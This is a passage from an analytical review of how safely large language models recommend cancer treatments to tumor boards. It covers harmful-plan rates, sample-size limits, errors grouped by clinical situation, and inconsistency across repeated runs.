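| MedGemma, temperature 0 | 37 (12.3%) | 76 (25.3%) | 187 (62.3%) | 70.3% | 0.566 |
| MedGemma, temperature 1 | 44 (14.7%) | 68 (22.7%) | 188 (62.7%) | 73.5% | 0.610 |

Gemini's kappa of 0.792 is near the top of the "substantial" range, but it doesn't show that seven of the model's plans were harmful. MedGemma agreed with the board more often at the higher temperature, and its harmful plans rose from 37 to 44. That increase could be due to chance, but the improved agreement clearly didn't make the model safer.

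Seven harmful plans out of 300 is a rate of 2.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.7%. A board that discusses 30 patients a week sees about 1,500 a year. If the same rate applied there, Gemini would produce about 35 harmful plans a year, with a range of 14 to 71 based on the interval.

The count also depends on how the graders distinguished risky plans from harmful ones. The board chose surgery or another procedure for nine patients, and Gemini proposed palliative chemotherapy for six of them. The graders rated six of Gemini's nine plans for these patients as potentially risky, presumably the same six, and none as harmful. If all six procedures were meant to cure, following Gemini could have deprived six patients of a chance of being cured, which is a critical error under the definition used here. Counting those plans as harmful would raise the total from 7 to 13, or 4.3%.

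MedGemma's harmful plans were mostly overtreatment. At temperature 0, 28 of its 37 harmful plans were for patients whom the board wanted to monitor without treatment. The model proposed chemotherapy before or after surgery for 49 of the 84 patients in that group.

The graders belonged to the board whose decisions served as the reference, so they may have been quicker to see harm in a plan that contradicted those decisions. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the researchers didn't record how often these occurred.

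### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model makes no serious errors in $n$ cases. If its true error rate is $p$, and errors in different cases are independent, the chance of this clean record is $(1-p)^n$. We can't rule out a rate until a clean record would be very unlikely at that rate. With the usual 5% cutoff, the highest rate that remains possible is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

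Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 27 cases without a serious error, the true rate could be about 11%. After 300 cases it could be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%.

The Romanian lung cancer study had 27 patients, and one of its two reviewers flagged none of the four models' plans as unsafe. Even if that reviewer was right every time, each model's true rate of unsafe advice could still be as high as one patient in nine.

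The uncertainty is just as large when a study does find errors. GPT-5-Thinking had three low-scoring plans out of 100 in Split. For three errors in 100 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, three or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.5%, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. The result is therefore consistent with a serious error rate anywhere from about one patient in 160 to one in 12.

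Most oncology studies are too small to narrow down the rate of serious errors. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients, an average of 124 per study. The gynecologic cancer study *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* is larger than most, with 242 cases, and it cites another with 599. The table shows the highest serious error rate that would still be possible at each sample size in the best case, where nobody found a serious error.

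| Cases | Study of this size | Rate still possible after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Buhr and colleagues, head and neck cancer | 18% |
| 27 | Romanian lung cancer study | 11% |
| 124 | Average study in the review by Konzmann and colleagues | 2.4% |
| 242 | Gynecologic cancer study | 1.2% |
| 300 | Colorectal cancer study | 1.0% |
| 599 | Larger gynecologic cancer study | 0.5% |

All 3,845 patients together would be enough to get below 0.1%, but the studies differed in their models, cancers and definitions of an error, so their results can't simply be added up.

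These samples are large enough to estimate agreement, because agreement is common. Liu and colleagues found 95.2% agreement in 125 patients with pancreatic cancer, with an interval of 89.8% to 98.2%, which is precise enough to be useful. But if 1% of a model's plans contained a fatal error, a sample of 125 cases would include none about 28% of the time.

A safety test can also reject a good model. Suppose a hospital accepts only models that make no serious errors in 300 cases, to be confident that the rate is below 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. The hospital could instead allow up to one error in about 470 cases or three in about 770. Either rule would give the same confidence and reject fewer good models, but specialists would have to review about 170 or 470 more plans, and their time is the main expense.

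### What rate would be acceptable

A fixed limit such as 1% is easy to test but hard to justify, because the people who would otherwise write Ruth's treatment plan also make mistakes. A model that makes critical errors in 1% of cases would be an improvement if her hospital's board makes them in 3%, but if the board's rate is 0.1%, the model would make them ten times as often. On this view, the standard should be the board's own error rate.

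Wu and colleagues similarly argue that AI should be compared with the available alternatives. Specialist care is hard to get in many places, and doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than any model they tested. In the earlier version of their study, ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the cases without AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians' score, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower than the physicians. The score combines mild, moderate and severe errors, so it doesn't show whether the physicians or the models made fewer severe errors.

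A study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, rated errors by physicians and models on the same harm scale. High-harm errors appeared in 8 of 256 records from DeepSeek (3.1%), 5 of 256 from ChatGPT (2.0%) and 2 of 256 from physicians (0.8%). The models' rates are hard to judge without the physicians' rate for comparison. The study reports the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-square test that treats the records as independent gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the evidence that physicians were safer is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

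Hardly any such evidence exists for tumor boards. The closest figures come from two studies. In the Mainz study by Buhr and colleagues, one of 17 board plans changed. In the Romanian study, both reviewers flagged one of 27 real treatments, with an interval of about 0.1% to 19%. Neither figure is a rate of critical errors. The Mainz study could find only oversights that a model pointed out, and the Romanian treatments weren't necessarily chosen by a board.

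The gap is mainly due to study design. In the review by Konzmann and colleagues, 29 of the 31 studies compared models with real boards' decisions. When a study uses the board's decision as the correct answer, the board's error rate is zero by definition. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* acknowledges that neither guidelines nor board decisions are an absolute standard in every case. To measure the board's errors, outside experts would have to grade both the board's and the model's plans for harm without knowing who or what produced each one.

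The board's rate of serious errors may not be the right standard everywhere. A model that makes twice as many serious errors as a specialist board could still be safer than a lone doctor at a hospital with no cancer specialists. This is a good reason to choose the comparison locally, but not to use a fixed limit, which would also ignore differences between hospitals.

Another objection is that equal error rates can carry different risks. Different boards mostly make different mistakes, whereas a model used in 200 hospitals could make the same mistake in all of them. For a given error rate, the expected number of harmed patients is the same, but a shared mistake could harm many similar patients before anyone noticed. It would also be easier to correct once someone did. Because of the risk of shared mistakes, a hospital could reasonably require a lower error rate from the model, though how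 much lower is a matter of judgment.

Comparing two low rates also takes far more cases than testing one against a fixed limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a board with a 1% rate and a model with a 2% rate, researchers would need about 2,300 plans from each. Giving the board and the model the same patients would reduce that number only if they tended to make mistakes on the same patients. BEACON, the French study that will compare boards and models on potentially serious harm, has 100 invented cases. If its experts find no harmful recommendations from one of the models, that model's true rate on similar cases could still be 3%.

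## Which clinical situations produce the most errors

A tool's overall rate of unsafe advice depends heavily on the mix of patients it is used for. Suppose a tool gives unsafe advice for 2% of patients with early cancer and 20% of patients with advanced cancer. At a hospital where four in five patients have early disease, the tool's overall rate is 5.6%. At a referral center where four in five have advanced disease, the rate is 16.4%, nearly three times as high.

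An overall rate can even make the safer of two tools look more dangerous. Suppose a second tool has rates of 1.5% and 15%, so it is safer than the first for both groups. If its developers tested it only at the referral center, they would report an overall rate of 12.3%, more than twice the 5.6% that the first tool's developers found elsewhere.

Scene-stratified error analysis avoids this problem by counting errors separately for each *clinical scene*, meaning the type of situation in which a treatment decision is made. Examples are incomplete staging, optional treatment after surgery, and progression after earlier treatment.

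### How to count errors by scene

The researchers define the clinical situations before anyone runs the model. If they waited until they had seen the errors, they could draw the boundaries around wherever the errors happened to fall. Someone who tests 20 unrelated ways of dividing the patients at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck alone ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

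Next, someone who hasn't seen the model's answers assigns each case to a clinical situation, using only what the doctors knew at the time. Ruth's case belongs under incomplete staging before her lymph node biopsy and under potentially curative treatment for stage III disease afterward. Some cases fit two situations, so the researchers need a rule for choosing one.

Specialists then label each error by type and, separately, by severity. Leaving surgery out of Ruth's plan and leaving out a routine follow-up scan are both errors of omission, but only the missing surgery could deprive her of a chance of cure.

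The fourth step is to report an error rate and an interval for each clinical situation. If the 5.6% error rate came from 250 patients, with 4 errors among 200 early cases and 10 among 50 advanced cases, the rates would be 2% for early disease (95% interval about 0.5% to 5%) and 20% for advanced disease (about 10% to 34%).

Finally, a hospital can reweight the rates to match its own patients:

$$R = \sum_s m_s\, e_s$$

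Here $e_s$ is the error rate in scene $s$, and $m_s$ is the share of the hospital's patients in that scene. This gives the 16.4% for the referral center, with an interval of roughly 8% to 25%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 advanced cases, so a study should include more patients from difficult scenes than an ordinary hospital sees.

Reweighting assumes that the error rate within a scene is the same everywhere. If the referral center's patients have had more prior treatments than the advanced patients in the test, the center's true error rate could be higher than 16.4%.

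### Breast cancer from stage I to stage IV

The breast cancer study by de Almeida and colleagues is well designed for comparing stages because it includes 18 real patients from each of the four. All 72 came from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. Medical students, supervised by a physician, summarized each case and listed what the patient's doctors had decided.

The researchers gave the summary and the real decisions to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which could also search the medical literature. It wrote 1,147 scoring criteria, typically about 15 per case, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, if a patient's oncologist had ordered genetic testing, a criterion could award points for recommending it. The systems under test received only the summary.

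The criteria are based on real decisions hidden from the tested systems, rather than only on a model's opinion. Like concordance, though, they can reward a system for repeating a doctor's mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage on criteria it wrote.

The researchers compared seven ways of using a model. Four used a single model, either alone or with web search, research abstracts, or abstracts and full papers. The fifth had a coordinator and four specialist agents, and the sixth added a fact-checker. In the seventh, the coordinator created its own helpers, and a fact-checker reviewed the result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with the seventh method, earning 59.4% of the available points after penalties. A plan can lose points for leaving out something minor, so this score doesn't mean that 40% of the advice was unsafe.

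Averaged over all the systems, scores were 0.545 for stage I, 0.481 for stage II, 0.441 for stage III and 0.534 for stage IV. The gap between stages I and III is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Averaging over many systems doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all answered the same 18 cases per stage. Still, it would make sense for stage III to be hardest, because doctors often have to combine drugs, surgery and radiation in the right order.

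De Almeida and colleagues also report that scores were higher for drug treatment than for other parts of the plan. This is misleading, because the four scores are contributions that add up to the total, and drug treatment had the most criteria. Dividing each contribution by its share of the criteria gives a fairer comparison for the best system:

| Part of the plan | Share of criteria | Contribution to score | Contribution ÷ share |
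|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 39% | 0.242 | 0.62 |
| Surgery | 15% | 0.105 | 0.69 |
| Radiotherapy | 16% | 0.106 | 0.68 |
| Further tests | 30% | 0.142 | 0.47 |

The last column is only a rough guide because some criteria are worth more points than others. It suggests that the system did worst on further tests, but it doesn't show that the system did best on drugs.

One oncologist also spent nearly 16 hours checking every claim in ten of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers and found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 missing ones. The ten cases covered all four stages, but the published counts don't separate the errors by stage, part of the plan or severity. The evidence for differences between stages and parts of the plan therefore comes entirely from automated scoring.

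### Optional treatment after surgery

After a surgeon removes a tumor, the board must decide whether the patient needs chemotherapy. Guidelines clearly recommend it for some patients, while for others either chemotherapy or observation is acceptable.

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* examines this decision for 30 patients at a German hospital, ten each with pancreatic, stomach, and colorectal cancer. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant guidelines and ran each case three times. A surgical oncologist wrote the reference answers from the German guidelines.

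Of the 90 outputs, 14 differed from the reference in a major part of the treatment. Six recommended too much treatment, six recommended too little, and two gave no definite answer. The researchers also sorted them by situation:

| Situation | Major deviations |
|---|---|
| Recommended treatment after surgery when it was optional or observation was appropriate | 6 |
| Omitted treatment after surgery despite relevant risk factors | 4 |
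| Didn't fully consider cancer in the lining of the abdomen | 2 |
| Didn't fully consider a second cancer | 2 |

The errors cluster around treatment after surgery partly because of the study's design. Every patient had just had surgery, and the model had to say what should come next. The table also shows each situation's share of the errors, not its error rate. Six errors among patients with optional treatment would be a rate of 10% if 60 of the 90 outputs were for such patients, but 50% if only 12 were. The study doesn't report how many outputs were for these patients.

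The 14 deviations are also not independent, since one difficult patient could account for three. Based on the majority answer for each patient, five of the 30 patients had a major deviation (17%, with an interval of about 6% to 35%). In four of those five, the hospital's board had also departed from the guideline, so some cases were evidently hard for everyone or had good reasons for an exception.

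Tumor boards often disagree about optional treatment. *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations* describes how boards in Germany, Austria and Switzerland would treat the same invented patients. For a patient with stage II colon cancer and no special risk factor, 81% of centers would give no chemotherapy. When the tumor had grown through the bowel's outer surface, about a third would give none, 28% would give a single type of drug, and 39% would add oxaliplatin, which can cause lasting nerve damage. A model that recommended oxaliplatin in that case would match the most common choice but disagree with most centers.

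Models may still lean toward more treatment in this setting. *Stage II colon cancer* (Birsin, Jeral and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-5 with a board on 179 patients who had had surgery. The model and the board agreed on whether to give chemotherapy in 91.1% of cases, but on both whether to give it and which kind in 70.4%. In most disagreements, ChatGPT recommended stronger treatment.

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026), a review of 29 publications, reports that the board in that study later saw ChatGPT's answers for the disputed cases and changed its own recommendation in about half of them. Most of the changes added chemotherapy. The board may have corrected its own undertreatment or deferred to ChatGPT.

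ASCO AI in Oncology (2026), in *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, reports much higher rates of unsafe advice after surgery for cancer of the womb lining. Experts identified major safety issues in 22.9% of answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 48.6% from GPT-5.3 Instant and 54.3% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 35 cases were invented to cover a broad range of situations, so they may include more difficult cases than a typical board would see.

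The womb cancer study also defined a safety issue broadly, as any plan that could plausibly lead to clinically meaningful overtreatment, undertreatment or other inappropriate care. In the colorectal study from Ankara, graders called 2.3% of Gemini 2.5's plans harmful and another 14.0% potentially risky. Gemini's rate of "major safety issues" in the womb cancer study was ten times the Ankara rate if the term covers only harmful plans, but less than one and a half times the Ankara rate if it also covers potentially risky ones. Even this comparison is uncertain because the models, cancers and cases differed.

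The researchers then gave the models the full guideline and retested them on the 12 cases that none had answered completely correctly. Cases with safety issues fell from eight to zero for Gemini and from ten to four for Claude, but stayed at five for ChatGPT. The guideline probably helped, since the cases depended on recent staging rules and risk groups. But the models might have done better on a second attempt anyway, and ASCO AI in Oncology doesn't describe a retest without the guideline.

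### Missing information and the right pathway

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* introduces the largest set of test questions, the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark. The benchmark has 1,586 questions based on NCCN guidelines and 419 based on published reports of patients with colorectal cancer. The researchers tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 and scored the answers with a fixed computer program.

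The program can attach 14 failure labels to an answer. Twelve describe clinical problems, and two describe unreadable or badly formatted answers. The clinical labels cover errors such as acting when more information is needed, stopping unnecessarily, taking the wrong branch of a guideline, confusing curative and palliative treatment, ignoring a biomarker, and recommending a contraindicated drug. These labels are much more informative than just marking an answer wrong, but they don't show how severe an error is. Taking the wrong branch, for example, could cause anything from a short delay to a lost chance of cure.

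For 36% of the guideline questions and 66% of the case questions, none of the nine models gave a fully correct answer. The two sets of questions have different standards, so this gap does not establish that models know the guidelines but fail with individual patients. A correct answer to a guideline question follows the guideline, while a correct answer to a case question largely reproduces the drugs the patient's doctor chose. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could recommend a sensible standard treatment and still be marked wrong.

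Differences among the guideline questions are more useful, because the questions all share the same kind of standard. The table leaves out a sixth type, which has only three questions.

| Task | Questions | Solved by none of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among permitted options | 920 | 22% |
| Identify the evidence needed to choose a pathway | 69 | 35% |
| Ask for missing information | 348 | 47% |
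| Choose the right guideline pathway | 110 | 65% |
| Move to another part of the same guideline | 136 | 77% |

The last task arises, for example, when a patient's breast cancer spreads to her brain and her doctors must consult the recommendations for brain metastases. These groups are large enough that chance can't explain the main differences. The researchers also based the question types on the structure of the guidelines, not on the models' mistakes.

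The scoring may still exaggerate the differences. The program compares the wording of a model's next step with the guideline's, so it could mark a correct but differently worded answer as only partly right. Two oncologists checked the expected answers to 80 of the questions that no model had solved, and both considered the answer wrong for only two. But only three of the 80 were case questions, so this check does little to support the 66% figure.

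GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted without enough information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, in about 21% of guideline questions, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. Viculin and colleagues found the same kind of error in Split, where models recommended aggressive treatment before confirming an uncertain stage. In the womb cancer study, the experts left decisive information out of six cases. Gemini asked for more information in five of them, and ChatGPT and Claude each did so in three.

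The 21% figure doesn't apply directly to a tumor board. According to the researchers, about 84% of the guideline questions called for more information before acting, whereas most patients have had the main tests by the time a board discusses them. If all of GPT-5.5's premature decisions occurred in that 84%, it made them on about 24% of those questions. If one in five of a board's cases lacked decisive information, such errors would then occur in about 5% of all its cases. Newer models have also replaced most of the nine models, so the types of mistake are probably a better guide than the rates.

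### Recurrence, drug choice and rare tumors

When a cancer comes back, the right treatment depends on what the patient has already received, how well it worked and what damage it did. In *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology*, Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in this situation on 599 consecutive cases from a board in Athens. They defined major discrepancies in advance, such as a different main treatment or a missing drug treatment.

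The odds of ChatGPT disagreeing with the board were 2.79 times as high for patients with recurrent disease as for newly diagnosed patients (confidence interval 1.52 to 5.12). If they disagreed on 8% of newly diagnosed patients, for example, they would disagree on about 20% of patients with recurrence. Cancer type, early or advanced stage, and performance status had no clear independent effect. This is one of the better results on clinical situations because the study is fairly large and many of its patients (243) had recurrent cancer. However, it measures disagreement with the board, not harm. The paper also has some numerical errors, such as listing four vulvar cancers when the totals require 41.

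Pergialiotis and colleagues found that ChatGPT and the board disagreed much more about stage than about treatment. They assigned different stages to 32.6% of the patients with womb cancer, a disease whose staging rules now include molecular features. A wrong stage is worth recording as a separate type of error because it can lead to several wrong treatments.

In *When AI joins the table*, two specialists compared GPT-4o's treatment plans for 138 soft tissue sarcoma patients with a German board's decisions. The drug regimen was wrong in 18 of the 64 cases that needed one (28.1%), and the order of treatment was wrong in 32 of 138 (23.2%). The general type of treatment got the lowest score in 16 cases (11.6%). GPT-4o is now an old model, but drug choice and treatment order are still worth checking separately.

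The sarcoma study included too few patients with the rarest subtypes to confirm or rule out that models struggle with rare tumors, although Liu, Wang and He cite it as evidence that they do. The study found no significant difference between subtypes (p = 0.138). The median score was 1.0 for three patients with desmoplastic small round cell tumor, which is very rare, and 0.875 for 22 patients with leiomyosarcoma, the most common subtype in the study. Two patients with rhabdomyosarcoma had a median score of about 0.6.

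### Whether models overtreat frail patients

Several reviews warn that models recommend too much treatment for frail patients. This would be a serious safety problem, since chemotherapy that a healthy 60-year-old can tolerate may kill a frail 80-year-old. The warning is plausible because guidelines focus largely on the cancer, and a short case summary may include little about how the patient manages at home.

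The evidence that AI models overtreat frail patients is weaker than the warnings suggest. The review by Liu and colleagues bases its claim that models do worse with older and frail patients on the colon cancer study by Birsin and colleagues. In that study, ChatGPT mostly erred toward stronger treatment than the board recommended, and it agreed with the board less often for patients aged 70 or over and for those with a performance status of 2. These findings don't show that ChatGPT recommended stronger treatment mainly for frail patients. The review itself states that this tendency was strongest for younger, healthier patients.

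Other studies don't clearly support the claim either. Performance status had no clear effect on agreement in the Athens study. In the German gastrointestinal study, ChatGPT followed the guideline for three of the five patients with a performance status of 2 or 3 and for 18 of the 25 fitter patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the sarcoma study, GPT-4o did best at considering earlier treatments, other illnesses and similar details, and completely failed to do so in only four of 138 cases. But a model can mention a patient's frailty and still recommend too much treatment.

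Another possible reason for lower agreement in older patients is that boards change their advice with the patient's age and models don't. *Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations and treatment concordance* reports on older women with breast cancer. Among patients for whom the board considered chemotherapy, it recommended the treatment for 54.0% of those in their sixties and 13.6% of those aged 80 or over. A model that recommended chemotherapy for 54% of both groups would appear to overtreat at least 40% of the oldest patients.

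Whether the board or such a model would be right depends on the treatment. *Management of Elderly Colorectal Cancer Patients* cites an analysis of 426 patients aged 70 or over with stage II disease, in which chemotherapy after surgery did not significantly improve survival. The interval ran from a 49% lower risk of death to a 6% higher one, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit. In a separate trial, adding oxaliplatin did not significantly benefit patients aged 70 to 75. A board therefore has good reason to be cautious with oxaliplatin, but weaker grounds for withholding all chemotherapy.

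The evidence shows that models can agree less with boards about older patients, but not that they specifically overtreat frail ones. Researchers could test for overtreatment by giving a model two versions of the same case that differ only in frailty. If they changed Ruth's performance status from 1 to 3 and the model still recommended the same surgery and full-dose drugs, it would be failing to account for something that should change her treatment. Specialists in the care of older patients could then judge whether each plan offered too much or too little treatment.

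### Comparing the scenes

The table combines the most common patterns. It omits error rates because the studies define errors differently, and some count only disagreements.

| Scene | Typical error | Supporting studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete staging or missing information | Choosing treatment before asking for a decisive test | Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark; ASCO AI in Oncology; Viculin and colleagues | Mostly test questions or invented cases |
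| Choosing the guideline pathway | Following the wrong branch | Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark | Automated scoring, with no measure of harm |
| Optional treatment after surgery | Adding treatment when observation is acceptable | German gastrointestinal study; Birsin and colleagues | Boards often disagree with one another |
| Treatment in several steps | Wrong drugs or wrong order | *When AI joins the table* | Old model, compared with one board |
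| Recurrent cancer | A different main treatment from the board's, or overlooked earlier treatment | Pergialiotis and colleagues; Buhr and colleagues | Few data on actual harm |
| Older or frail patients | Lower agreement, possibly overtreatment | Birsin and colleagues | Overtreatment not clearly linked to frailty |

Small groups make it hard to apply these findings to a particular hospital. In the German gastrointestinal study, ChatGPT fully agreed with the guideline for all ten patients with stage I disease, five of ten with stage II, six of eight with stage III and neither of the two with stage IV. The p-value for this difference was 0.006, but the researchers tested 13 characteristics, and a simple correction for multiple testing raises it to about 0.08.

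Applying those rates to the stages of the 300 patients in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, 17.3% of whom had stage IV disease, lowers the expected agreement from 70% to 56%. But the stage IV rate comes from only two patients, so its interval runs from 0% to 66%. If the rate were 66%, the expected agreement would be 68%. Uncertainty in the stage IV rate could therefore explain most of the drop. The comparison is also uncertain because 20 of the 30 patients in the German study had cancer of the pancreas or stomach, not colorectal cancer.

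A full safety test would need far more patients. Even if a model made no serious errors in the test, ruling out a serious error rate above 1% in each of the six situations would take about 300 cases per situation, or 1,800 in all. The 599 cases from Athens, split evenly, would provide about 100 per situation, enough to rule out only rates above about 3%. A hospital with limited specialist time could start with the situations where a mistake is most likely to deprive a patient of a cure, such as incomplete staging before a decision about surgery.

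## Whether the same patient gets the same recommendation

A model can write a safe plan for a patient on one run and a dangerous plan on the next. Most tumor board studies, including those in Split and Athens, ran each case only once, so they could not detect this.

Suppose a model recommends full-dose cisplatin for Ruth, despite her severe kidney disease, in 10% of runs. One run would reveal the problem only 10% of the time. If a share $q$ of runs is unsafe and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs reveals the problem is

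$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

| Share of runs with unsafe advice | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

BEACON, the French study, will run each case five times. If a problem occurs in 10% of a case's runs, it is more likely than not that none of the five will show it. Researchers would need 29 runs of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

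Running each case once can still give a fair estimate of the overall error rate if the study has enough patients. But it can't distinguish a model that always gives unsafe advice for the same 30 patients out of 300 from one that has a 10% chance of giving unsafe advice for each patient, because both would produce about 30 unsafe plans. The two models need different remedies. Running each case three times and using the majority answer would cut the second model's unsafe plans to about 3%, but it wouldn't help the first model, whose developers would need to find out what the 30 patients have in common.

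### Why the answers change

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* defines *repeatability* as how well a model's answers agree under identical conditions, and *reproducibility* as how well they agree when a specific condition, such as the user, changes.

Most of the variation under identical conditions comes from the random choice of tokens, which a temperature of 0 largely but not completely removes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), a study of removing patients' identities from medical notes, found that cloud-based models' results still varied at temperature 0. Performing the same calculation in a different order or on different hardware in a data center can cause tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally likely, these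 differences can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterward. If one run called Ruth's tumor "resectable" and another "unresectable", the two plans could have different aims.

Konzmann and colleagues reviewed tumor board studies and concluded that how researchers questioned a model affected the results as much as which model they chose. A doctor who asks which chemotherapy Ruth should have, for instance, has already suggested that she needs some. The order of the facts might also matter, with a kidney result having more influence at the top of a long file than near the end. Researchers can test this by shuffling the file and running the model again.

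Finally, the developer may update the model without telling its users. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* recommends testing a locked version, which the developer can't change during the study. It also recommends a separate session for each case, since a model can carry information from one patient's case into the next.

Together, these causes can produce a lot of variation. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed each patient's medications ten times. Its assessments were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. The automated scorer's results varied only about a fifth as much when it repeated its scoring, so most of the variation came from the reviews.

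### Three answers for each of 242 patients

The most detailed repeat-run study of a tumor board comes from Adana, Turkey. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) used 242 consecutive gynecologic cancer cases: 102 of the womb lining, 85 of the ovary, 40 of the cervix and 15 rare tumors. They excluded patients with incomplete staging and those the board had discussed only for palliative care.

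A researcher who didn't know the board's decisions summarized each case. The team then gave the summary to ChatGPT-5 three times, in separate conversations with the same prompt. The model gave the same core recommendations all three times for only 90 patients (37.2%). A model update is unlikely to explain most of the variation, because each patient's three runs took place on the same day.

The percentages that Asoglu and colleagues report for the other 152 patients correspond to these numbers:

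| Decision that varied | Patients | Share of all 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 51 | 21% |
| Surgery | 35 | 14% |
| Genetic testing | 24 | 10% |
| Radiotherapy | 18 | 7% |
| Fertility-sparing treatment | 14 | 6% |
| Newer drugs | 10 | 4% |

The rows add up to 152, so the study apparently counted each patient once. If a patient's surgery and drugs both varied, the table would show only one of them, so it may undercount how often some decisions varied.

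The 37.2% figure also limits how often any two answers can agree. When three answers aren't all the same, at most one of the three possible pairs matches. On average, a doctor who asked twice about each patient would therefore have received different core recommendations for at least 42% of them.

Consistency was lower for advanced cancer (28.9%) than for early cancer (42.8%). It was also low for patients who needed newer drugs (25.0%) or genetic testing (26.5%). These groups probably overlap, because patients with advanced ovarian cancer often need both.

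Two oncologists also graded the board's and ChatGPT's plans from 1 to 5 without knowing the source. Converted to percentages, the board's average grades from the two oncologists were 93.8% and 93.4%, and ChatGPT's were 89.4% and 89.7%. ChatGPT's plans got a 1 or 2 in 5.0% of evaluations, compared with 1.4% for the board's.

Asoglu and colleagues report "fair" agreement between ChatGPT and the board, with a kappa of 0.258 for one grader and 0.334 for the other. The paper doesn't describe comparing the treatments directly, so these kappas seem to measure whether the two plans for a patient got the same grade. Two plans could both get a 5 despite recommending different treatments, or get a 4 and a 5 despite recommending similar ones. A ceiling effect like the one in Split may also have lowered the kappas. They are therefore weak evidence about how often ChatGPT and the board chose the same treatment.

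Consistency varied widely across other studies. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2025), cited by Konzmann and colleagues, covered 362 patients, and 32% of responses were fully consistent. Konzmann and colleagues also cite a head and neck cancer study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. In the German gastrointestinal study, all three runs agreed for 61 of 90 combinations of patient and guideline.

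The way consistency is measured can explain part of such differences. Suppose a model recommends surgery in three of four runs and chemotherapy in the other. It scores zero on a test that requires all four answers to match. Pairwise agreement is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs match. If researchers compare the three later answers with the first, one differs if chemotherapy came last, but all three differ if it came first. Jo and colleagues reported pairwise agreement as well as the comparison with the first answer, so their results didn't depend entirely on which answer came first.

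### Which differences matter

Some variation is harmless, such as when a model switches between two equally good drug combinations that a guideline allows for Ruth. Variation matters a great deal if the model recommends surgery on Monday and palliative treatment on Tuesday.

The Adana study doesn't separate these two kinds of variation. It rated consistency from 1 (completely different answers) to 5 (identical answers), and the average score was 4.06. If the 90 consistent cases all scored 5, the other 152 averaged about 3.5, so many of the differing plans probably had much in common. But the average doesn't show how many patients got a safe plan on one run and an unsafe one on another.

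In examples from the breast cancer study by Liao and colleagues, ChatGPT's recommendations for the same patient varied in ways that would change care. According to a post republished by OncoDaily (2025), ChatGPT assessed a 43-year-old woman whose hormone-sensitive breast cancer had spread to her bones. It recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a drug that slows cancer cell division and is a standard part of treatment for this disease, in only one of three runs. It also recommended drugs to protect her bones in only one. A study that used only the best run would have missed both omissions.

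Pass-or-fail scores can hide the same problem. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested AI agents that place medical orders, using de-identified patient records. An agent could get the same benchmark verdict on every run while placing materially different orders. Researchers should therefore compare the drugs, doses, tests and operations ordered, and have specialists decide whether each difference would change the patient's care.

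Variation also gives doctors a way to get the answer they want. A surgeon who favors an operation could rerun a case until the model recommended it, then show the board only that plan. A hospital could prevent this by fixing the number of runs and saving every answer.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

If repeated runs of a model give Ruth three different plans, her doctors have good reason to look more closely. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disagreement between runs can predict which answers are wrong.

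Thirteen doctors, twelve of them board-certified oncologists, traced the records of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer through the NCCN guideline's decision tree. They averaged 46.5 minutes per patient and arrived at 48 different final treatments. The researchers then ran eight model setups ten times on each case.

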